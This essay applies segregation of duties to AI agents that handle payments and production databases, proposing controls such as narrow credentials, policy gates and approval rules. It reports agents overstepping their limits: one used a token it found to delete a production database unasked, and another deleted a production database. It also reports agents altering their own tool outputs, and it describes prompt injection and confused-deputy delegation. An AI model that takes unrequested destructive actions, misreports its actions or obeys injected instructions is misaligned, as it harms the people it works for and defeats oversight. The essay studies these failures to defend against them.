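# Segregation of duties for AI agents that can delete data or move money

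## What segregation of duties is and what it assumes

Segregation of duties is the accounting rule that no one party may propose, approve, carry out and record the same sensitive transaction. (Computer scientists more often call it "separation of duties".) For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's bill cannot also approve the payment, so a clerk who invents a supplier needs someone else's help to get the bill paid. The rule also limits honest mistakes, because a second person looks at the bill before it is paid. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, quotes the database security researchers Ravi Sandhu and Sushil Jajodia, who described the rule as "going back to the very beginning of commerce".

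Companies have begun to hand some of this work to AI agents. An agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text. The model reads a request and picks a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next tool until the task is over. If the tools include a bank's payment interface or a console for a company's main database, a wrong choice can lose money or destroy records. Segregation of duties seems like a natural safeguard, though accountants developed it for people, and its protection depends on what it assumes about the parties.

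### Four duties and one payment

ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, says in *Implementing Segregation of Duties* that the most widely adopted model for dividing a transaction keeps four duties apart: authorisation, custody, recording and verification. ISACA's *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* explains them. Authorisation covers any activity that leads to the approval of a transaction affecting assets. Custody means responsibility for the asset itself, for example when someone ships goods or receives payments. Recording means creating the records. Verification includes checking that transactions were authorised. In payment work, verification is usually reconciliation, which means comparing the records with independent evidence of what happened, such as a bank statement.

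Suppose a water company receives an invoice for $18,400 from a pump supplier. A clerk records the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account in the ledger. A manager checks the invoice against the order and the delivery note, then authorises payment. Someone in the treasury department, who holds the bank credentials and therefore has custody of the money, releases the payment. At the end of the month, an accountant who took no part in these steps compares the bank statement with the ledger, looking for payments that appear in only one of them or whose amounts or payees differ.

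When one person holds two of these duties, there is no colleague in place to notice something wrong. A clerk who both records and authorises invoices can invent a supplier and approve the bill. A treasury officer who also keeps the ledger can send money to a private account and write an entry to cover it. One who also does the reconciliation can divert a payment and then report that the statement matches.

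Segregation of duties does not always require a different person for each duty. Li and colleagues point out that this requirement may be too strict for a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, checking the delivery against the invoice, and authorising payment. A company might instead require at least three people across the four steps, and bar anyone from both ordering goods and authorising payment for them. Duties can also be separated between departments or legal entities, as ISACA describes. For example, a subsidiary may need its parent company's authorisation to invest.

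### Maker-checker, dual authorisation and the two-person rule

Three arrangements often pass for the same thing, and they protect against different failures.

Maker-checker is the banking form of segregation of duties, in which one person enters a transaction and another confirms it. The maker must finish the proposal before the checker examines it, and has no further say after handing it over. Maker-checker separates only proposing from approving, so a bank still has to decide who holds the money and who reconciles the accounts.

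Dual authorisation adds an approver, so two people must each agree to a proposal before it runs. They can approve in either order, as long as the proposal has already been created. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, distinguish between order-dependent and order-independent steps like these. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) describes a working example, the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the details, then two officers, one from a Green team and one from a Yellow team, read them on the screen and approved them with separate passwords. The device computed an eight-digit code only after both approvals, and the receiving branch could check that code. Managers activated one or two officers from each team every morning, which was meant to make collusion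 harder. Several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors accepted them.

The two-person rule requires two people to take part in the same act at the same time. In a Minuteman missile silo, two officers turn two keys together, and the key slots are too far apart for one officer to reach both. The crew first compare the launch order with a sealed code to confirm that it is genuine, and are not asked to judge whether it is wise. A two-person rule therefore stops one person from acting alone, but it may not add a second opinion on the merits of the act. Maker-checker and dual authorisation are worth having only if the approver forms such an opinion, which is normally what a company wants from someone approving an agent's payment or database command.

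### How the rule entered computing

The computing literature usually begins with Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper offers eight design principles for systems that many people share, because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. One of the eight, "separation of privilege", is that a two-key lock is more robust than a one-key lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the observation to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973, and illustrate it with bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. An organisation can give the two keys to different holders, and then no single "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects.

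Two details of that passage matter for agents. It lists "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" as possible key-holders, so software could be a party to the arrangement from the start. The principle also covers more than segregation of duties, since it applies whenever a system requires two conditions before granting access, even if one person can satisfy both by entering a password and a code from their own phone. Segregation of duties adds the requirement that different parties hold the keys.

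David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of segregation of duties into computer security in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems chiefly protect secrets, while a business cares more that its records are correct. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a meeting that the US National Bureau of Standards and other bodies held that October to discuss the paper.

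The Clark-Wilson model has two main mechanisms. The first is the well-formed transaction: users may change protected data only through approved programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. A payment program, for instance, debits one account and credits another by the same amount. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations, each of the form

(user, program, data items),

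and refuses any operation that does not appear on the list. The other mechanism is segregation of duties. It applies to the transactions, and also to the programs, since whoever certifies a program may not run it.

Li and colleagues explain that the model needs both well-formed transactions and segregation of duties because well-formed transactions keep the data internally consistent, but a computer cannot directly observe the outside world. The ledger program can confirm that debits equal credits, but not that any pumps arrived. Clark and Wilson therefore split the operation among different people, so that someone who saw the delivery or knows the order can catch a false record. They also suggested choosing those people at random, which would make a conspiracy "only safe by chance", in Simon and Zurko's paraphrase.

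Simon and Zurko describe a practical weakness in the model. A security administrator had to work out the list of permitted combinations by hand while remembering whose duties had to be kept separate. Because this was hard, administrators seldom updated the list as the organisation changed.

### Static and dynamic separation

A company can enforce the division in two ways. Static separation lets no one hold both roles. Write U(r) for the set of users who may act in role r. Then for two incompatible roles A and B, static separation requires

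U(A) ∩ U(B) = ∅,

that is, the two sets have no member in common. Li and colleagues give a more general version for a task that should need at least k people: no group of k − 1 users may hold, between them, all the permissions that the task requires. With k = 2, this means that no single user can complete the task alone.

The general version describes the goal, and the rule about roles is one means to it, but a system can follow the rule and still miss the goal. If an administrator puts every permission for paying suppliers into a single role, keeping that role's members out of other roles achieves nothing. Li and colleagues also prove that checking whether a set of role rules secures the goal is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They add that the check translates into a standard logic problem, for which good practical algorithms exist.

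Dynamic separation lets the same person hold both roles but never use both on the same transaction. Write D(u, s, x) for "user u performed step s on transaction x". Then for every user u, every transaction x and every pair of incompatible steps s and t,

not [D(u, s, x) and D(u, t, x)].

Nash and Poland argued that this is how offices work. In their example, processing an invoice takes three steps: entering it, verifying it and authorising payment. A purchasing officer with nothing else to do will help to enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself. Their rule lets a user act on an item only if he has authority for that type of action and has performed no other action on that item. To enforce it, they proposed a label on every invoice with a space for each step, where the system records who performed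 it. Simon and Zurko later defined a looser form that lets one person take several steps on an item, but not all of them.

Dynamic separation depends on that history, and a system without it can fail in a way that is easy to miss. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user called Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator then replaces that permission with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

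The term "dynamic separation of duties" can mislead. In the American standard for role-based access control, the usual method of granting permissions through job roles, the "dynamic" constraint only stops a user from having two roles active in the same session. Someone could enter an invoice as a clerk, log out, log in again as a supervisor and approve it. Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint does not suit segregation of duties at all. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr likewise found that the standard model cannot express Nash and Poland's rule, and proposed adding a history of past actions. A buyer who reads that a product supports "dynamic separation of duties" should therefore ask whether it checks a user's past actions or only the roles active in the current session.

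### Why a second check works

Against honest error the argument is arithmetic. Let m1 be the share of wrong transactions that the first checker misses, and m2 the share that the second misses. If they miss errors independently, the share that gets past both is

m1 × m2.

Suppose two people check a batch of invoices in turn, and 100 of the invoices are wrong. If the first checker misses 10 per cent of the wrong invoices, 10 get through. If the second misses 20 per cent of those, 2 get through. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that a checker stops, so checkers with catch rates of 90 and 80 per cent have a combined catch rate of 98 per cent. This assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that the second checker is no more likely to miss an invoice because the first one missed it. If both checkers tend to miss the same invoices, the share of wrong invoices that gets through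 can rise as far as the smaller of the two miss rates, here 10 per cent.

Fraud needs a separate argument, because a dishonest clerk picks the amount, supplier name and moment that the approver is most likely to wave through. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes will therefore understate how often the approver misses fraud. Simon and Zurko observe that when one person both creates and approves purchase orders, it is easy and tempting to approve a phony one. Once two people must act, the fraud requires a conspiracy, which "raises the risk of disclosure and capture". Even asking a colleague to join in exposes the plan before any money has moved.

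Segregation of duties does not protect against people who successfully collude. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, states that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent fraud because employees may collude. The RGL250's two teams and Clark and Wilson's random selection were both meant to make collusion harder.

### What the control assumes, and where an agent strains it

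These two arguments depend on four assumptions: the parties are distinct, they judge independently, they fear the consequences of being caught, and they work at comparable speeds. Among office workers, most of these hold without special effort. With an AI agent, all four are less reliable, though some are easier to restore than others.

The first assumption is that the parties are distinct. Computer systems grant permissions to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal, which in practice is usually an account, and one person may have several accounts. Simon and Zurko therefore say that duties must be separated between users, and that separate principals are not enough. The problem is greater with agents, because a company can start two copies of one model, name one account "clerk" and the other "supervisor", and satisfy every formal rule given above. It is doubtful that the company then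 has two parties in any useful sense. Two parties can also appear as one. An agent that works through an employee's own login leaves that employee's name on everything it does, so the history that dynamic separation relies on records the agent's proposal and the employee's approval under the same name.

To judge independently, an approver must look at the evidence. The manager in the pump example compared the invoice with an order and a delivery note, neither of which the clerk had written. If an agent prepares the payment and also writes the summary that the manager reads, any mistake it makes in reading the invoice will appear in the summary, and the manager is unlikely to notice it. A second AI system in the manager's place may miss the same mistakes as the first.

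People and software differ most obviously in their exposure to sanctions. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, and the argument about disclosure and capture gives it no reason to refuse. An outsider may not even need to recruit it. In an attack called prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, which the agent can then follow as if its user had given them. A fraudulent supplier who wouldn't dare bribe a clerk could put such instructions in an invoice at almost no risk.

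Still, the loss may matter less than it first appears. The clerks who used the RGL250 never entered a name or a password. Their employers held the two officers individually accountable for their approvals, including the accuracy of what the clerk had typed, so banks accepted a maker they could not identify. An agent could fill the clerk's role on the same terms, but the control would then depend almost entirely on how well the approvers check its work.

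That is why speed worries me less as a matter of convenience than as a threat to the check itself.

An approver in an office can keep up because the person preparing the work is also slow. If a clerk enters 60 invoices a day and a supervisor spends two minutes on each, checking takes two hours. If an agent proposes 1,000 a day, checking them with the same care takes more than 33 hours, so the supervisor must either read less of each invoice or let the queue grow. Nash and Poland described a smaller version of this problem, in which only one authorised person might be in the office at lunchtime. They warned that if the rules forbid work to continue, staff will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. Their remedy was to let another authorised user redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it. That frees one person to approve, but it doesn't help an office in which every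 approver is already behind.

### An accounts-payable agent and a database agent

Two agents illustrate these strains. The first works in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. It reads emailed invoices, matches them with orders and delivery records, enters them in the ledger and proposes payments. Its typical serious error is a payment to the wrong account, perhaps because a forged invoice listed new bank details.

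The other agent maintains a production database, the live database that a company's customers and staff rely on. It changes the structure of tables, removes old records and applies updates. Its typical serious error is to delete data the company still needs. Both errors result from a high-impact action, one that does large or hard-to-undo harm if it is wrong.

The four duties come from accounting, but they carry over to the database once the data takes the place of the money.

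| Duty | Paying a supplier | Changing a production database |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | A manager approves the payment | An engineer who did not propose the change approves it |
| Holding the asset | Whoever has the bank credentials | Whoever has credentials that can alter or delete the data |
| Recording | The entry in the ledger | The log of commands |
| Reconciling | Comparing the ledger with the bank statement | Comparing the data with the log and an independent backup |

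The two cases also overlap in practice, because the ledger is itself a database. GAO lists "processing transactions and managing databases" among the responsibilities that an agency may need to separate. An administrator with full control of the ledger's database, or an agent with the same credentials, could alter the record of a payment without opening the accounting program.

They differ most in the last row of the table. A bank produces its statement whether or not the company asks for one, and nobody in accounts payable can edit the bank's copy. A database has no such independent record unless the company creates one. If an agent's credentials let it delete the log and the backups as well as the data, one mistaken command can erase the data and the evidence that it existed.

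## Dividing permissions between agents, people and systems

Few companies decide to give one agent every duty. The agent usually gets them through the way someone connects it to other software. In the simplest case, an employee runs an agent on her own computer under her own login, and it can then do whatever she can do. An accounts-payable supervisor, for example, may have permission both to enter invoices and to approve them, on the understanding that she never does both for the same invoice. Unless the system enforces that limit, an agent using her login could enter and approve the same invoice.

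A broad access token has a similar effect. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The service that receives it typically checks whether the string is valid but not who sent it, so an agent that finds a token can use every permission attached to it.

An agent can also end up with duties that should be separate when its tools span several systems. Suppose a company connects its invoice agent to the mailbox, the supplier register, the ledger and the bank. Each connection is reasonable on its own, and each system's administrator approves only the connection to that system. The agent can now change a supplier's bank details, enter an invoice and pay it, although nobody approved that combination.

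### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent used a broad token to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for trials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent one deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The command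 deleted the volume, which held production data, in nine seconds.

Crane says that the backups were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, all stored outside Railway.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have waited 48 hours. Railway has since added a delay to the API.

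The two accounts disagree about whether Railway tokens could be limited. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that the PocketOS token had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

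This disagreement is narrower than it looks. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and he doesn't mention limiting them to particular operations. He describes fine-grained permissions only for OAuth, which lets outside applications act for a user. If the web domains belonged to production services, a project token that could manage them might also have been able to delete the production volume.

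Abdelwahab and Crane also differ about the backups. Abdelwahab says that the command made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but that Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite and has recovered the data. Crane was writing about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. Recovery took two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

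Some reports misdate the deletion, which happened on Friday, 24 April 2026. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane, writing that Saturday, said the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and that 23 April was the day before it. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives 24 April.

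Of the four duties, the token gave the agent custody of the data, and Railway's interface treated possession of the token as authorisation. The agent therefore proposed the deletion, authorised it and carried it out. In *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Ben Palacio draws on his experience of government finance systems to argue that no AI system should set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs. The PocketOS agent did at least the first two.

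Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such explanations after the event. But Crane confirms that written safety rules were in place. Those rules prohibited certain actions without removing the agent's ability to take them.

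In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells software-building tools, also deleted a production database. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, note that Replit's chief executive promised the affected user a refund, but only out of goodwill. They add that people harmed by an agent may have to prove their claim from logs held by the provider they are claiming against.

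### An identity and a narrow credential for each agent

The remedy starts with giving each agent an account that nobody else uses. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes that a system check every action against both the agent's identity and the authority someone has delegated to it. A ledger entry might then read "entered by invoice agent 3, for M. Okafor", instead of naming only Okafor.

An agent's credential should allow only what its job requires. An invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, look up orders and delivery records, and add draft invoices to the ledger, but it doesn't need access to the bank. A database agent can have full access to staging without permission to change production.

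Credentials should also expire quickly. An agent that finds a fifteen-minute token in a file the next day cannot use it. But expiry would not have stopped a nine-second deletion made with a live token, so tokens also need a narrow scope.

A company can go further and keep credentials away from the agent altogether, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls credential separation. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a program called a vault that stores the credentials and gives the agent only a reference, or "handle", to each one. To call a service, the agent presents the handle, and the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token that works only for that call. Having the vault make the call is safer because the agent then never holds a credential that it could leak or reuse. The vault becomes the executor, the component that holds the credentials and carries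 out an approved action.

*AI Identity* also describes a way to stop an agent from approving its own access. The agent requests access from the company's login service, which sends a prompt to the user's registered device and issues a token only after the user agrees. If that device is the user's phone, an agent that controls her computer but not her phone cannot approve the request.

The executor should also write the log, because an agent that can edit the record of its own actions holds the recording duty. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. That figure comes from one unusual incident, so it is weak evidence about ordinary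 invoice agents, but it is still a good reason to keep the log where the agent cannot write to it.

Permissions must also end when the reason for them ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent has stopped. It argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work in progress, because a check made only at the start of a long task would not detect a later withdrawal.

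None of this helps if a wider credential is lying around. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent permission to delete production data, so a review of the permissions its owners had meant to grant would have found nothing wrong. A company should review everything the agent can reach. Write this as

R(a) = G(a) ∪ F(a) ∪ H(a),

where G(a) is the set of permissions that the company has granted to agent a, F(a) is the set attached to any credential that a can find and use, and H(a) is the set belonging to other agents that will act at a's request. At PocketOS, F(a) included full control of the company's Railway account.

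### Which accounts-payable duties conflict

Once a company knows what each agent can access, it can compare that with a conflict table, which lists the duties that no single party may combine. The table below shows five accounts-payable duties in pairs, with what someone holding both could do.

| Duties held together | What one party could do | May one party hold both? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a supplier and changing bank details | Set up a false supplier, though others must still approve its invoice and release the money | Yes, if someone else confirms new bank details with the supplier |
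| Creating a supplier and approving an invoice | Invent a supplier and approve its bill | No |
| Creating a supplier and releasing payment | Invent a supplier and pay it, if the system does not insist on an approved invoice | No |
| Creating a supplier and reconciling | Ignore payments to an invented supplier when checking the accounts | No |
| Changing bank details and approving an invoice | Redirect a real supplier's payment and approve it | No |
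| Changing bank details and releasing payment | Switch the account just before payment and switch it back afterwards | No |
| Changing bank details and reconciling | Redirect a payment and report that the payee is correct | No |
| Approving an invoice and releasing payment | Approve a false or inflated bill and pay it | No |
| Approving an invoice and reconciling | Approve a false bill and explain away any discrepancy | No |
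| Releasing payment and reconciling | Send money elsewhere and report that the bank statement matches | No |

The table rules out nine of the ten pairs, so the five duties need at least four parties. One can maintain supplier records, and the other three can approve, release and reconcile payments, one each. Three people are enough if ordinary software releases payments by a fixed rule, such as paying only approved invoices, and none of them can change that software alone.

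The invoice agent from the earlier example has none of these five duties and should not gain any, because it is exposed to prompt injection. If it can only add drafts to the ledger, a forged invoice cannot make it change a supplier's bank details.

The system must also recognise which steps belong to the same payment. Suppose Okafor changes a supplier's bank details in March and approves its invoice in June. A history kept separately for each invoice will show only the approval. To catch the conflict, the system has to link the March change to every later payment that uses the new account.

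### When one agent asks another for approval

A company could give each duty to a different agent and still leave one party in control. Suppose agent A enters invoices, and agent B may approve any invoice under $5,000. A tells B to approve an invoice that A entered, and B does so. The ledger shows two names and neither agent has conflicting permissions, but A has in effect approved its own invoice.

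*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a failure in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Security researchers call this a "confused deputy". The same thing can happen between people, when a clerk sends a request to a manager who signs whatever arrives.

Checking agents one at a time will not find conflicts in their combined permissions. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a technology company with agents in four separate business systems. Each system's security team had approved its own agent's permissions, and no single agent had conflicting access. When a sale closed, the agents posted the revenue, bought outside services to fulfil the contract, and raised the sales staff's commissions. Nobody reviewed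 the economics of the whole transaction. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the profit margin.

Acciarri and Sullivan work for the consultancy PwC, which sells advice on such controls. They do not name the company in their case, which reads like an illustration, so it does not show how common the problem is. But the case does not depend on an unusual system or a malicious agent. They recommend checking for conflicts across the whole chain and giving each transaction an identifier that every system shares.

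One partial remedy is to limit what agents can pass to each other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent handing over part of a task should pass on only the permissions which that part requires. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also records every handover and the permissions that remain after it, so an auditor can follow the chain. If K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who starts a task, and K₁ to Kₙ are those of the agents that handle it in turn, the last agent can use at most

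K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ,

that is, only the permissions that every party in the chain has. When B acts on A's behalf, it can no longer approve an invoice, because A has no such permission to pass on.

A's proposal then needs to reach an approver another way, through a policy gate. This is software outside the model that uses fixed rules to allow a proposed action, refuse it or send it to an approver. The gate selects the approver, who acts on their own authority and treats A's message as a claim to check.

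An agent might also try to avoid approval by handing an action to another agent with looser rules. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. If any agent on the path requires approval for the action, the whole path requires it. The system will not proceed without evidence of that approval, but the company must still decide who can give it.

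Limiting permissions along each chain does not settle that question, because one person may control two chains. Okafor has permission to enter some invoices and to approve others. She starts agent A to enter an invoice and agent B to approve it. Both agents hold only permissions that she has, so each chain passes the test above. But both agents are following her instructions, so she has put through a payment alone.

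Shared instructions can have the same effect even when different people start the agents. If both agents read one document that explains which invoices to accept, anyone who can edit it alone can influence both the proposal and the approval. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for managing documents that agents read. The system can prohibit the author of a version from approving it for use, even if the author is normally a reviewer. It enforces this rule in its programming interface, so people cannot evade it by bypassing the screen. But the rule is off by default, and until an organisation turns it on, agents can use new documents immediately.

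Dividing work between two agents with the same controller still reduces some risks. If only agent A reads incoming email, a hidden instruction in an invoice does not reach agent B directly, and someone who steals A's token cannot use it to release money. But the company should not count B as a second party.

### A rule that a company can test

These cases suggest that every request should be traced to the person or agent who started it, and that this party should not be allowed to approve it, directly or through an agent it controls.

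To make this precise, let C(p) be the set containing a party p, anyone who started p (directly or through another agent), and anyone who can change p's instructions alone. For a human p, C(p) contains only that person. Suppose parties p₀ to pₙ started, prepared or passed on a request. Then q may approve it only if

C(q) ∩ [C(p₀) ∪ … ∪ C(pₙ)] = ∅.

Anyone who took part in a request, or who controls a party that did, may not approve it or control its approver. If Okafor asks agent A to pay a bill, she cannot approve the payment, and neither can agent B if she started B. Her colleague Lindqvist can approve it if he took no part in the request and does not control A.

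GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, applies a similar rule to its coding agent, Copilot. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which others can review before it joins the main code. Someone who asks Copilot to write a pull request can approve it, but their approval does not count towards the number the project requires. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says another reviewer must approve the change.

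Two recent additions make it less clear how far this protection extends. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) let Copilot's review feature automatically examine pull requests written by Copilot's own agent. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting that counts Copilot's approval towards the required number. The setting is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and any new change to the code cancels the approval. The announcement does not state whether the setting applies to pull requests that Copilot wrote. If it does, and a project requires only one approval, one person could ask Copilot for a change and merge it on Copilot's approval without involving another person.

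A company can find out whether its own system follows the rule by trying to break it.

| Attempt | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Okafor asks agent A to enter an invoice, then approves it herself | Refuse |
| Okafor starts agent B in a new session the next day, and B approves A's invoice | Refuse |
| Agent A starts agent B and asks it to approve the invoice | Refuse |
| A colleague's agent approves the invoice, but Okafor can edit that agent's instructions alone | Refuse |
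| The invoice arrives with part of its history missing | Refuse |
| Lindqvist, who took no part and does not control agent A, approves the invoice | Accept |

The last attempt is included because a system that refuses everything would pass the other five. The new session matters because some designs, like the role-based standard, check only the current session. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for example, attaches the chain of parties and their earlier actions to a session, and uses both to limit which operations they may combine.

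If one administrator can edit every agent's instructions alone, the rule will stop any agent from approving another agent's request, since the administrator controls both. The company can solve this by requiring a second person to approve each change to the instructions, much as ContextNest does for documents. Alternatively, it can have people approve agents' requests, in which case the rule bars only the administrator from approving them.

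The rule also depends on being able to trace each request back to whoever started it. *AI Identity* reports that when one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way verify who started the request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification of every agent after it.

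Within one company, a policy gate can refuse any request whose history is incomplete. The gate has less information when an invoice comes from a supplier's own agent, because the company usually cannot check what happened before the invoice arrived. The gate can treat the person or agent who accepted the invoice as the party that started the payment. But if an employee secretly controls the supplier, the recorded history will not show it, and the employee may still appear eligible to approve the invoice.

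## Deciding which actions need a second approval

Lindqvist may be authorized to approve agent A's invoices, but he does not have time to review every one, so the company must decide which requests the policy gate sends him.

### Allowing, refusing or asking

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that applies refusal rules first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. The order matters because if the allowing rules came first, a rule permitting payments under $500 would let the agent pay $300 to a supplier the company has blocked. Sending everything else to a person also covers actions that nobody wrote a rule for.

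*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy engine with the same outcomes. Its examples of operations that may need a person include financial transactions, infrastructure changes and changes to production systems. These categories are too broad for the two agents here, since every payment is a financial transaction and the database agent works on production all day. The company needs criteria for deciding which actions within these categories need a second approval.

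One criterion is whether anyone can undo the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes classing actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, depending on how far a second action can reverse them. In its banking example, every transfer is non-compensable and goes to a person. Developers seem to care about reversibility too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, and more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

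For payments, the amount and the other party to the transaction also matter. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* reports that payment size, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when a person steps in. In accounts payable, a first payment to a new supplier is unfamiliar activity, and an invoice whose bank details differ from the supplier register is conflicting information.

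*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark of payment authorisation for agents, gives some idea of how many transfers can be stopped by checking the recipient. Across three of its levels, the gate refused 187 transfer requests, 148 because the recipient was not on an approved list and only 13 because the payment broke a limit. These proportions depend on the requests in the test, and the benchmark had no ordinary tasks to show how often the list blocks a legitimate payment. New suppliers won't be on the list yet, so a company would probably want to send payments for unlisted recipients to an approver instead of refusing them.

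For the database agent, the most important factor is whether a command affects production or a test system. The gate should determine this by checking the resource that the command will change, and ignore the agent's description of its task. The PocketOS agent, for example, was working in staging when it deleted a volume that held production data.

A company might sort some typical actions like this:

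| Proposed action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Draft an invoice that matches an order and a delivery note | Allow |
| Pay $300 to an established supplier at its usual account | Allow |
| Pay a new supplier for the first time | Ask an approver |
| Pay an account that someone added to the register last week | Ask an approver |
| Pay a supplier on the company's blocked list | Refuse |
| Delete old rows in staging | Allow |
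| Delete a table in production | Ask an approver |
| Delete the production backups | Refuse |

Some of these decisions need no human judgement because the gate can look up the answer. One retail policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), an agent tried to send a refund to a credit card when the customer had paid by gift card. The gate blocked the request and returned the policy, the customer accepted the gift card, and the agent submitted a corrected request for $989.70. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) attaches the same rule to the tool that processes returns. When a customer in its example demanded a refund to a PayPal account, the agent refused and passed the case to a person. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the rule succeeds.

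### When a review is worth its cost

When no fixed rule can settle whether an action needs a second approval, the company has to weigh the cost of a review against the losses it would prevent. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss the company could not recover, d the chance that the approver catches a wrong action, and c the cost of the review, including the delay.

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the approver stops a share d of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is

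p × L × (1 − d) + c.

The review is worth its cost when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to

p × L × d > c.

The left side is the expected loss that the approver prevents. Dividing by p × d gives the smallest loss that justifies a review:

L > c / (p × d).

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong and a review costs $5. A second approval is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds about $5,600 if the approver catches 89 per cent of wrong actions, or about $36,800 if the approver catches 13.6 per cent. Both catch rates come from a study of coding, so they only illustrate how much the threshold can vary with the catch rate.

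The $18,400 pump invoice falls between the two thresholds. If the company would lose the whole amount, a $5 review by the stronger approver prevents an expected loss of about $16. A review by the weaker approver prevents about $2.50, which is less than the review costs. Under the formula, each approval is worth less when approvers are poor, even though a company with poor approvers may want to require more of them.

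Even when a weak approver is not worth consulting, the company may still need to refuse the action. Suppose the database agent proposes deleting an old production table. The deletion would save $500 in storage, but the company would lose $2 million if the table is still in use. At p = 0.001, the expected loss without review is $2,000, which is more than the saving, so the company should not allow the deletion unreviewed. The stronger approver reduces the expected loss to $220, which makes the deletion worthwhile even after the cost of the review. With the weaker approver, the expected loss is still $1,728, so the company should refuse the deletion or first make a tested backup to reduce L.

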